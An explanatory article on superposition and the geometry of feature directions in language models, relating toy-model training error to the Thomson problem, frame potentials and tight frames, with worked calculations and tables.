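# Geometric structures in the internal representations of large language models

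## Activations, features and the problem of spreading charges on a sphere

Geometric structures in large language models are regular arrangements of the vectors with which these models compute. A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have reported opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, circles, helices and spheres among these points. In some small networks, the shapes match the arrangements that equal electric charges take when they repel one another on a sphere. Finding those arrangements is called the Thomson problem, which physicists have studied since 1904.

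This research belongs to interpretability, which *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes as the subfield that tries to make AI systems more legible to the people who build and study them. Engineers can train a model without understanding how it works, because they choose a training procedure that sets the model's billions of numbers rather than setting them by hand.

### From text to vectors

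A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next.

Most large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model stores a token vector for each token in its vocabulary and begins by replacing each input token with its vector. These vectors have a few hundred entries in small models and several thousand in large ones. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. One part of the layer, attention, uses the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. Another part transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with an output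 token vector for each candidate next token and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

That comparison is an inner product. The inner product of two vectors u and v multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

The inner product of two vectors u and v equals the length of u times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives that cosine, which researchers call the cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1 and a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Doubling the second vector raises the inner product to 2 but doesn't change the cosine similarity.

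In high dimensions, two randomly drawn directions are usually nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity has a typical size of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. Finding two nearly perpendicular vectors in a language model is therefore unremarkable by itself.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is a month" or "is written in French". The word is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively uses the one in which a feature is a property that would get its own neuron (a single unit of the network) if the network were large enough.

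The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature by a direction in activation space. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has the feature direction Wᵢ, the activation is the sum

a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The best-known evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The hypothesis requires only the step from features to activation to be linear. A network may need many non-linear steps to work out that a passage is in French, but the hypothesis concerns how it stores the result. Elhage and colleagues expect this format because most of the computation in a neural network consists of linear functions, and a linear function can pick out a direction with one inner product. They accept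 that a network could use non-linear codes over several layers, but suspect that such codes are inefficient. Circles and helices do not easily fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, since a position on a circle takes two directions to describe.

The angles between word vectors are hard to interpret because the same model behaviour is compatible with more than one geometry. If we multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix M and apply the inverse of M to the weights that follow, the model's output does not change. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain why the individual entries of a word vector have no special meaning. M can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and stretching changes angles, so finding a shape does not by itself show that the model computes with it. The normalisation steps in real transformers restrict the choice of M, which reduces this problem but does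 not remove it.

### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but text has far more properties worth tracking than an activation has entries. If the angles between directions may deviate slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions overlap.

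The cost appears when a later layer reads a feature out. Taking the inner product of the activation with Wⱼ gives

Wⱼ · a = xⱼ(Wⱼ · Wⱼ) + the sum of xᵢ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) over all other features i

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference, a false reading of feature j caused by other features. The size of the interference depends on the inner products between directions and on how often the other features are present. The sparsity S of a feature is the probability that it is absent from a given input. Most properties of text are very sparse. For example, few sentences mention a month, and fewer still mention a particular chess opening.

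Two features in a single dimension show the trade-off. If the first has direction +1 and the second −1, the network stores one number, h = x₁ − x₂. To recover the features, it applies the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The estimate of the first feature is ReLU(h) and the estimate of the second is ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the estimates are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. Without the ReLU, the second estimate would have been −0.8. If both features are present, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the estimates are 0.3 and 0, which are both too low by 0.5.

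Whether sharing a dimension reduces the error depends on how often both features are present at once. Suppose each is present with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other, with a strength distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The average squared error of the shared arrangement, summed over the two features, is p²/3. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always guessing the average value of the second has an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has four times the error of this alternative when both features are always present, but only about a ninth of it when each is present a tenth of the time. Sharing has the lower error when p is below 4/7.

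The opposite signs matter because the ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active at a time. If both features had used the direction +1, the first feature alone at 0.8 would have produced an estimate of 0.8 for the second, and the ReLU would not have removed this positive interference. A network can remove small positive interference by subtracting a constant before the ReLU (a negative bias), but this also weakens the true signal.

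Trained networks behave much as this arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models, which are small networks, to compress many features into few dimensions and then recover them. They used synthetic data, so they knew the true features. Linear models kept only as many features as they had dimensions, however sparse the features were. Models with a ReLU did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, the ReLU models began to store extra ones, first as opposite pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate polytopes. The experiment shows that superposition occurs in neural networks, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of the geometry carries over to large models.

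### The Thomson problem

Directions that work better when they point further apart resemble charges that repel each other. J. J. Thomson asked how like charges arrange themselves on a sphere in 1904, while working on a model of the atom in which electrons sat inside a ball of positive charge. Physicists soon dropped the model, but the problem survived because, as Amore and Wales (2026) note in *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles*, similar arrangements occur in virus shells, colloids and carbon cages.

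Place N equal charges at points x₁, …, x_N on a sphere of radius 1. With the physical constants set to 1, the energy is the sum of one over the distance for every pair:

E = Σ 1/|xᵢ − xⱼ|, over all pairs i < j

The Thomson problem is to find the arrangement of charges on a unit sphere with the lowest energy E. Two charges go to opposite poles, a distance of 2 apart, and the energy is 1/2. Three charges form an equilateral triangle with sides of √3, so each of the three pairs contributes 1/√3 and the energy is √3. Six charges form an octahedron, in which twelve pairs are √2 apart and three pairs are 2 apart, so the energy is 9.985.

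| Charges | Best arrangement | Energy | Smallest angle between two charges, seen from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | opposite points | 0.500 | 180° |
| 3 | equilateral triangle | 1.732 | 120° |
| 4 | regular tetrahedron | 3.674 | 109.5° |
| 5 | triangular bipyramid | 6.475 | 90° |
| 6 | regular octahedron | 9.985 | 90° |
| 7 | pentagonal bipyramid | 14.453 | 72° |
| 8 | square antiprism | 19.675 | 71.7° |
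| 12 | regular icosahedron | 49.165 | 63.4° |

Eight charges on a sphere have the lowest energy when they form a square antiprism rather than a cube. Twisting one face of a cube by 45 degrees against the opposite face, so that no corner sits directly above another, lowers the energy below the cube's value of 19.741. The two squares then move slightly closer together and each grows a little. The most symmetrical arrangement therefore need not be the best one, and the same is true when a network packs its features.

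Proofs lag far behind the numerical answers. In 2016 Mehta, Chen and colleagues, in *Kinetic Transition Networks for the Thomson Problem and Smale's 7th Problem*, listed exact solutions only for 2 to 6 charges and for 12. In September 2026 Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere*, published a proof that the antiprism is the best arrangement of eight. They checked it in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and credit its main ideas to the AI model GPT-6 Astra. For seven charges, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations*, cite a machine-checked proof that Hung Tran posted on 28 September 2026. Shen (2026), in *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson*, claims another, with the pentagonal bipyramid as the unique answer. The solved cases are now 2 to 8 and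 12, though the work on seven is only weeks old.

For large N nobody knows the best arrangement, because there are so many local minima, arrangements that no small shift of the charges can improve. Mehta and colleagues found 1,183 of them for 132 charges and 9,774 for 150. Amore, Figueroa and colleagues searched more thoroughly in *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem* (2025) and concluded that the number grows exponentially, at a faster rate than earlier estimates. In October 2026 Amore and Wales lowered the best known energies for most of the largest sizes they tried and reported that their program was still finding improvements. The next month Shao and colleagues found still lower energies for 912, 1,382 and 2,502 charges, by about one part in a hundred million. A trained network can therefore be compared with the exact Thomson solution only for small numbers of points.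 The classical problem also uses a sphere in three dimensions, whereas a language model's activations have thousands, although the same problem can be posed on a sphere of any dimension.

The botanist Pieter Tammes posed a related problem in 1930 while studying the spacing of pores on pollen grains. The Tammes problem is to find the arrangement of points that makes the smallest distance between any two as large as possible. Because this criterion depends only on the closest pair, while Thomson's energy depends on every pair, the two problems can have different solutions, as they do for eight points. The closest charges in the Thomson antiprism are 1.171 apart, while in an antiprism with all its edges equal every pair is at least 1.216 apart.

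A family of force laws connects the two problems. Replacing 1/distance with 1/distanceˢ in the energy gives Thomson's problem when s = 1 and approaches Tammes's problem when s is very large, because the closest pairs then outweigh all the others. Kryvonos and colleagues collect the known results for this family. For 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 points, the best shape is the same for every positive s. For five points, the triangular bipyramid is best up to s ≈ 15.05, and a pyramid on a square base is best beyond that. For eight points, the height of the antiprism changes with s.

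Features that form a tetrahedron or an octahedron match the arrangement of Thomson's charges, but almost any other rule of repulsion would produce the same shape, so the match is weak evidence for Thomson's force law. Arrangements of five, seven or eight points test the force law better.

### Repulsion, data or method

Regular shapes can come from the data as well as from repulsion. Months follow one another in a cycle, so a network that places its vectors according to how words are used might arrange the twelve months in a ring even if it had dimensions to spare and nothing pushed them apart. The method of analysis can also produce a shape. Any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and a handful of random vectors of equal length in a space of thousands of dimensions have tips at nearly equal distances from one another, so they form an almost regular simplex before any training.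 A researcher can also produce a figure by choosing which points to plot and which plane to plot them on. The shapes found in language models could therefore result from repulsion, the data or the method of analysis, and different shapes may have different causes.

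## How a network's training error becomes a problem of repelling points

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the repulsion between feature directions comes from the training error. Under a few assumptions, the part of the error that depends on the directions can be rewritten as an energy summed over pairs of points on a sphere, as in the Thomson problem. The resulting force differs from electric repulsion, which affects the shapes a network should produce.

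### From squared error to a sum over pairs

The model has n features and m dimensions, with n larger than m. Its input x lists the strengths of the n features. A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses x into the activation h = Wx, and column i of W is the feature direction Wᵢ. The model then reads all the features back with the same matrix:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entries of WᵀW are the inner products Wⱼ · Wᵢ, and b holds one bias per feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of the weighted squared error

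Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are active. Each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others, so the average error L splits into

L = SⁿL₀ + Sⁿ⁻¹(1 − S)L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ adds up the expected errors for every choice of k active features. L₀ is the error on an empty input, one with no active features, and it penalises only positive biases. When few features are active at once, L₀ and L₁ dominate. For example, with 20 features that are each absent 99% of the time, 82% of inputs are empty, 16.5% contain one active feature and 1.7% contain more. The number of features matters as well as the sparsity. With 400 features at the same sparsity, inputs contain four active features on average, and only 7% contain exactly one.

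Suppose that only feature i is active, with strength xᵢ. The activation is then xᵢWᵢ. The model's estimate for feature i is ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + bᵢ), which should equal xᵢ, and its estimate for any other feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ), which should equal zero. Squaring these errors and averaging over strengths between 0 and 1 gives

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ Iᵢ(xᵢ − ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + bᵢ))² dxᵢ + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)² dxᵢ

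Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit, because it shrinks as the model represents more features, each with its own direction. The second sum, interference, grows as those directions crowd the space.

Four assumptions turn L₁ into a problem about points on a sphere:

- All features have the same importance, so the weights Iᵢ drop out.
- The set of represented features is fixed in advance, and the remaining features have Wᵢ = 0.
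- Every represented feature has a direction of length 1.
- All biases are zero.

The feature benefit is then a constant. Each interference term becomes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)² times the average of xᵢ², which is 1/3 for uniform strengths and doesn't depend on the directions. What remains for the model to minimise is

Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

over unit vectors in m dimensions. Levine gives the same expression under the same assumptions and describes it as reminiscent of the Thomson problem. Elhage and colleagues go a little further and call it a generalised Thomson problem with "a slightly unusual energy function". Mathematicians usually mean something narrower by that name, namely energies of the form 1/distanceˢ, as in *On the Minimax Spherical Designs* (2021).

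### How this energy differs from Coulomb's

The sum above can be called the ReLU energy. It counts each pair twice, once for the false reading that i causes in j and once for the reverse, while the Coulomb energy counts each pair once. The table below compares a single term's contribution at different angles. The last column gives the squared inner product without the ReLU.

| Angle between two unit vectors | Coulomb, 1/distance | With ReLU | Without ReLU |
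|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 72° | 0.851 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 90° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.577 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Two charges can never sit at the same point, because their energy would be infinite, but two features can share a direction and the error stays finite. Charges also repel at every distance, whereas features stop repelling once they are at right angles. Beyond 90 degrees the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so moving two features further apart does not reduce the error.

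This free region has room for 2m vectors and no more. Suppose we have a set of unit vectors with no angle below 90 degrees, and we pick one of them, v, and remove from each of the others its component along v. The inner product of any two others, u and w, changes from u · w to u · w − (u · v)(w · v). Both u · v and w · v are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and the new inner product is still zero or negative. The remaining vectors lie in m − 1 dimensions, and at most one of the others has become zero, the one equal to −v. Each repetition of this step therefore removes one dimension and at most two vectors, so m dimensions hold at most 2m vectors.

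With exactly 2m vectors, the ReLU energy is zero only when the vectors form m opposite pairs at right angles to one another. This shape is the cross-polytope, which is a square in the plane and an octahedron in three dimensions. With fewer vectors, many arrangements have zero energy. Three vectors in the plane do so whenever each of the three gaps between neighbours is at least 90 degrees. Both the equilateral triangle and vectors at 0, 90 and 180 degrees meet this condition, so minimising only the ReLU energy would not favour the triangle. Under Coulomb's law, the triangle has the lower energy, at 1.73 compared with 1.91 for the other arrangement.

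With more than 2m vectors, the ReLU energy must be positive, and regular shapes gain an advantage. Five vectors in the plane have an energy of about 0.95 as a regular pentagon, because each of the five neighbouring pairs contributes cos²72° twice. A square with a fifth vector added anywhere has an energy of 2. The pentagon has the lowest energy of any arrangement of five vectors. Any gap below 45 degrees between neighbouring vectors contributes at least 1, which is more than the energy of the whole pentagon. For gaps above 45 degrees, the contribution is a convex function of the gap, so equal gaps give the lowest total.

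The assumption of a fixed set of features matters because a model can also leave a feature out, which adds 1 to the error in the same units. With five features in two dimensions, a model could keep four of them as a square and leave out the fifth, for an error of 1, only slightly worse than the pentagon's 0.95. With six features, a hexagon has an error of 3, while a pentagon with one feature left out has an error of 1.95. The Thomson problem doesn't allow this choice, because the number of charges is given.

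### Biases and several active features

With a negative bias, the model sets small positive readings to zero as well as negative ones. Suppose that features are either absent or fully present, so that xᵢ is 0 or 1. Let c be the largest cosine between any two directions, and let all directions have the same squared length ℓ. A bias of −cℓ removes every false reading, and choosing ℓ so that ℓ(1 − c) = 1 makes the true reading exactly 1. L₁ is then zero for any number of features, provided that no two share a direction, so the repulsion in L₁ disappears for this kind of input. However, the vectors become very long when two directions are close, and the readings become badly wrong when several features are active at once.

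When feature strengths vary between 0 and 1, a bias also distorts weak signals, but it still reduces the pentagon's error. With unit vectors and no bias, the average error per active feature is 0.064. Longer vectors and a bias just large enough to cancel the interference lower it to about 0.026. Elhage and colleagues observed a milder form of this in trained models, where the bias was slightly negative and slightly longer vectors put the pentagon's corners outside the unit circle.

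The bias also lets directions be less than 90 degrees apart without interfering, down to some smaller angle. The bias needed to remove all interference depends only on the closest pair of directions. The Tammes problem also depends only on the closest pair, because its goal is to maximise the smallest distance between points. Training a model with a substantial bias may therefore be closer to the Tammes problem than to the Thomson problem.

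Inputs with two active features break some of the ties in L₁, because negative interference is no longer free. If two opposite features are both active, they cancel each other. For three unit vectors in the plane with zero bias, we can add up the errors over the three possible pairs of active features:

| Strengths of the two active features | Equilateral triangle | Vectors at 0°, 90° and 180° |
|---|---|---|
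| both exactly 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

The triangle spreads a moderate error over all three pairs, while the arrangement with right angles puts the whole error into one pair. Which is better depends on how the strengths are distributed. For three features in two dimensions, with the uniform strengths that Elhage and colleagues used, the arrangement with right angles should be better when the features are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the unsurprising optimum for three equal features, but neither L₁ nor this correction makes it the unique optimum.

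When more features are active at once, interference from several of them can add up in the same reading. Elhage and colleagues note that features in their models often interfere with only a few others, which makes this less likely and L₁ more representative of the whole error. This is one reason the comparison with repelling points can remain useful when the inputs are less sparse than the derivation assumes.

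### Removing the ReLU: the frame potential

A linear model has no ReLU and cannot discard negative interference. With equal importances, its error is proportional to

Σᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j}(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

under a simple assumption about the inputs. Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from earlier work on linear networks. It has the same two parts as before, but any departure from a right angle now costs something, in either direction.

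If all the vectors have length 1, adding the constant terms with i = j to the second sum gives the frame potential, FP = Σᵢⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)². John Benedetto and Matthew Fickus introduced it in 2003 as an analogue of the energy of repelling charges. Unlike the Coulomb energy, it has a minimum that we can calculate in a few lines. The m × m matrix WWᵀ, called the frame operator, has m eigenvalues. They add up to n, because each of the n unit vectors contributes 1, and the frame potential is the sum of their squares. A sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal, so each eigenvalue should be n/m, which gives

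FP ≥ m(n/m)² = n²/m

This is a form of the Welch bound. It applies when n ≥ m, and arrangements that reach it are called unit norm tight frames. In such a frame, the squared inner products of the n vectors with any unit vector add up to n/m, so the frame covers all directions equally. The corners of any regular polygon centered at the origin, at unit distance from it, form a tight frame in the plane.

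The bound also shows why linear models do not benefit from superposition. If a linear model keeps all n features at length 1, its interference is at least n²/m − n, or (n − m) · n/m. If it keeps m features at right angles and drops the rest, it has a smaller error of n − m. For three features in two dimensions, the two errors are 1.5 and 1. Shrinking the vectors can reduce the first error to the second but no lower.

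The frame potential is also much easier to minimise than the Coulomb energy. Benedetto and Fickus proved that all its local minima are global, whereas the Thomson problem has thousands of local minima once there are enough charges. Ambrus (2014), in *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames*, proves their result for real vectors, the kind that networks use. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, show that when an arrangement is in balance but not optimal, some of its vectors are crowded into a subspace with too few dimensions for their number, and a small movement in the right direction lowers the potential. They also prove, for complex vectors, that following the slope downhill leads to a tight frame from almost every starting point.

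The frame potential does not distinguish a vector from its opposite, since reversing a vector leaves all squared inner products unchanged. Four vectors in the plane can form a square or double up on two perpendicular directions, and both arrangements reach the bound of 8. With a ReLU, the square has an error of 0 and the doubled arrangement has an error of 4. *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a similar effect with ten vectors on an ordinary sphere. It compares a Coulomb-type penalty with a common training penalty that pushes WᵀW towards the identity matrix. For unit vectors, the square of the common penalty equals the frame potential minus a constant. The common penalty tended to leave vectors grouped together, while the Coulomb-type penalty spread them out. Liu and colleagues add a Coulomb-type penalty to the training error of image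 classifiers, so the Thomson energy is exact by construction in their networks, whereas the repulsion in the toy models arises from the task.

The next table compares the three energies for several arrangements. The antiprism has the best height for each energy separately.

| Vectors | Arrangement | Coulomb energy | ReLU energy | Frame potential (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in the plane | equilateral triangle | 1.73 | 0 | 4.5 (4.5) |
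| 3 in the plane | 0°, 90° and 180° | 1.91 | 0 | 5 (4.5) |
| 5 in the plane | regular pentagon | 6.88 | 0.95 | 12.5 (12.5) |
| 5 in the plane | square, plus one halfway between two corners | 7.52 | 2 | 13 (12.5) |
| 5 in space | triangular bipyramid | 6.47 | 0 | 8.5 (8.33) |
| 5 in space | pyramid with a square base on the equator | 6.66 | 0 | 9 (8.33) |
| 8 in space | square antiprism | 19.68 | 2.04 | 21.33 (21.33) |
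| 8 in space | cube | 19.74 | 2.67 | 21.33 (21.33) |

The triangular bipyramid consists of a triangle of vectors in one plane and an opposite pair at right angles to that plane. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses these five vectors as an example and finds that their frame operator has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the pair. Because the eigenvalues differ, the five vectors are not a tight frame, although the triangle and the pair are each tight within their own subspace. In the linear problem, this is the kind of unstable balance that Mixon and colleagues describe, with the pair as the crowded group. With a ReLU, however, the arrangement has zero energy and the vectors do not repel one another.

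Ivanov and colleagues argue that this splitting is general in toy models. They prove that when a model uses its full capacity, each feature falls into a single eigenspace of the frame operator, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. The theorem may not apply to a language model, whose weights need not meet the full-capacity condition.

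For models with many more features than dimensions, frame theory may be a better guide than the Thomson problem. It gives a lower limit on the largest interference between any two of n unit vectors in m dimensions, taken without its sign:

largest |Wᵢ · Wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

An arrangement that reaches this limit is an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions interferes by the same amount. The equilateral triangle is one, with an interference of 1/2. When n is much larger than m, the limit is close to 1/√m, which is also the typical interference between random directions.

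*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) applies these frames to the model of Elhage and colleagues, with features that are either 0 or 1. The model only has to identify which features are active, not recover their exact strengths. With a suitable negative bias, equiangular tight frames succeed for every set of active features whose size is at most of order √m. If the active features are random, frames that are nearly tight and have low interference succeed with high probability when up to about m/log n features are active on average. These guarantees cover inputs with many active features, which the derivation from L₁ leaves out, and they do not require the vectors to form a recognisable polytope.

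### Shapes that many forces share

Cohn and Kumar showed in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres* (2006) that the shapes that stay best under every inverse power law, such as the tetrahedron and the octahedron, also minimise a much wider family of energies. They write the energy of a pair of points as a function f of the squared distance r between them, and require f to be completely monotonic. Such a function can be differentiated any number of times, and its derivatives alternate in sign: f is never negative, its first derivative never positive, its second never negative, and so on. All inverse power laws satisfy this condition, including Coulomb's, for which f(r) = 1/√r. An arrangement is universally optimal if no other arrangement of the same number of points has a lower energy for any completely monotonic f.

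Cohn and Kumar proved that an arrangement is universally optimal if it has few different distances and covers the sphere very evenly. For the theorem to apply to an arrangement with k different inner products between distinct points, every polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 must have the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The octahedron has two inner products, 0 and −1, and meets this condition for polynomials of degree up to 3. Regular polygons, simplices, cross-polytopes and the icosahedron also qualify, as do some arrangements in higher dimensions, including one of 240 points in eight dimensions and one of 196,560 points in 24.

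The ReLU energy does not meet the conditions of this theorem. For unit vectors the inner product is 1 − r/2, so

f(r) = (1 − r/2)² for r below 2, and f(r) = 0 for r of 2 or more

This function never increases and is convex, but its second derivative jumps from 1/2 to 0 at r = 2, where the angle is 90 degrees. It is therefore not infinitely differentiable, as a completely monotonic function must be. A completely monotonic function also can't be positive at short distances and exactly zero at longer ones. The frame potential fails because its f rises again beyond 90 degrees, which pulls vectors back towards a right angle.

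Part of the result still applies, because for up to m + 1 points, Cohn and Kumar's proof that the regular simplex is optimal requires only that f be decreasing and convex. The proof replaces f with its tangent line at the distance between the simplex's corners. This line never lies above f, and its total over all pairs depends only on the sum of the squared distances. No arrangement has a larger sum than the simplex, so the simplex also minimises the ReLU energy, although many irregular arrangements reach the same minimum. The direct arguments above show that the cross-polytope and the pentagon are optimal too. The theorem does not guarantee that the icosahedron or the larger shapes are optimal under the ReLU energy.

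Triangles, tetrahedra, octahedra and pentagons are equally compatible with the ReLU energy and Coulomb's law, so finding them doesn't show which energy produced them. Other arrangements can be more informative, because universally optimal ones are rare and the best arrangement can depend on the energy function. *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres* reports that the best arrangement often changes in simple ways as the energy function varies. For five points, a square pyramid replaces the triangular bipyramid under steep forces.

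Even these cases do little to distinguish Coulomb's law from the ReLU energy. For five vectors in three dimensions, the ReLU energy is zero for both the bipyramid and the square pyramid, so a bipyramid is compatible with either force. For eight vectors, both energies are lower for the square antiprism than for the cube. The best antiprism also has nearly the same height under both, since the smallest angle between two of its vectors is 71.7 degrees under Coulomb's law and 72.0 degrees under the ReLU energy.

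## Experiments with independent features: pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra

The ReLU energy favours opposite pairs when a model stores twice as many features as dimensions, and a pentagon when five features share a plane. To see which shapes training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The features in each model were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only the sparsity varied between models.

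### Plateaus at one and one half

In these models a stored feature has a direction of length close to 1, and an omitted feature has a direction of length close to 0. The sum of the squared lengths, Σ|Wᵢ|², is therefore roughly the number of stored features. Dividing the number of dimensions by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature:

D* = m / Σ|Wᵢ|²

As the features became sparser, D* stayed near 1 at first and later near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2, a model with 30 dimensions stores 60 features, and Elhage and colleagues found that these features form opposite pairs. Thirty such pairs at right angles to one another make the cross-polytope, as the ReLU energy predicts.

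The move from 1 to 1/2 follows from the earlier calculation for two features in one dimension, where sharing had the lower error once the probability p that a feature is present fell below 4/7. The calculation is the same for every dimension and does not involve the total number of features. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observations that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of stored features, and that the number of available features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions.

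The plateau at 1/2 is wide because adding another feature causes positive interference, which the ReLU does not remove. With zero biases, a pentagon is only slightly better than a square with the fifth feature left out, as shown above. A negative bias increases the pentagon's advantage, but inputs with several active features reduce this advantage, so the pentagon is preferable only when such inputs are rare.

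### The fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself

D* is an average, so it does not reveal whether a model treats its features differently. Elhage and colleagues therefore defined the feature dimensionality of each feature i:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features together extend along its direction. A feature at right angles to every other feature has a dimensionality of 1. If two features are unit vectors pointing in opposite directions, the denominator is 1 + 1, so each has a dimensionality of 1/2.

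The dimensionalities for the other shapes follow from the angles between their vectors. In an equilateral triangle, each vector has an inner product of −1/2 with each of the other two. The denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, which gives a dimensionality of 2/3. In a regular tetrahedron, the inner product with each of the other three vectors is −1/3, so the denominator is 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 and the dimensionality is 3/4. In a regular pentagon, each vector is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the other two. The squared inner products are 0.0955 and 0.6545, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.0955) + 2(0.6545) = 5/2 and the dimensionality is 2/5.

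The feature dimensionalities are simple fractions because the shapes are tight frames. When k unit vectors form a tight frame in d dimensions, the denominator in the dimensionality formula is k/d, so each vector has a dimensionality of d/k.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions it occupies | Denominator | Feature dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
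| opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8/3 | 3/8 |

When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature against sparsity, many values lay on horizontal lines at the five fractions in the table and at 0, the value for omitted features. There was no line at 1, although D* has a plateau there. When all features are always present, the inputs vary equally in every direction of the 400-dimensional feature space, so representing single features gives no lower loss than representing mixtures of them. The model keeps 30 arbitrary mixtures, and the average dimensionality of a feature is 30/400.

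A feature's dimensionality does not always identify the shape it belongs to. Eight vectors that form a cube also have a dimensionality of 3/8, because the cube is a tight frame. The antiprism with the lowest Coulomb energy is not exactly tight, but its dimensionality is 0.374, too close to 3/8 to tell the two shapes apart on a plot. Elhage and colleagues also drew graphs of which features interfere with one another, and these can show whether the shape is a cube or an antiprism. Simplices are easier to recognise. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a tight frame with one more feature than dimensions must be a simplex, and they note that tightness alone does not determine any other shape.

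The triangles and tetrahedra are harder to explain than the pairs because they store fewer features per dimension. As the earlier comparison showed, with zero biases and strengths between 0 and 1, the triangle is slightly worse than an opposite pair with a third feature at right angles to it. The tetrahedron is also worse when features are sparse, with an error of about 0.37p², compared with 0.333p² for a pair with two separate features.

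Trained models can change the lengths and biases, however. When all three features are always present, a triangle with a squared length of 2/3 and a bias of 1/2 has an error of at most 1/12, which is as low as giving two features a dimension each and guessing the third. This triangle keeps all the differences between the three strengths and loses only their sum. Elhage and colleagues describe simplices as the smallest amount of superposition, because they leave out only one direction, the one in which all features rise together. Without that direction, some different inputs produce the same activation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that three equally strong features in a triangle cancel exactly. Their activation is then the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

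### A limited number of dimensions to share

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the feature dimensionalities in a model add up to roughly its number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently. Fred Zhang explained why in a comment published with their work, and Ivanov and colleagues later turned the explanation into a proof. It uses the frame operator F = WWᵀ and a quantity called the leverage score, ℓᵢ = Wᵢ · F⁻¹Wᵢ. If the directions span all m dimensions, the leverage scores add up to exactly m. The feature dimensionality can be rewritten as

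Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / (Wᵢ · FWᵢ)

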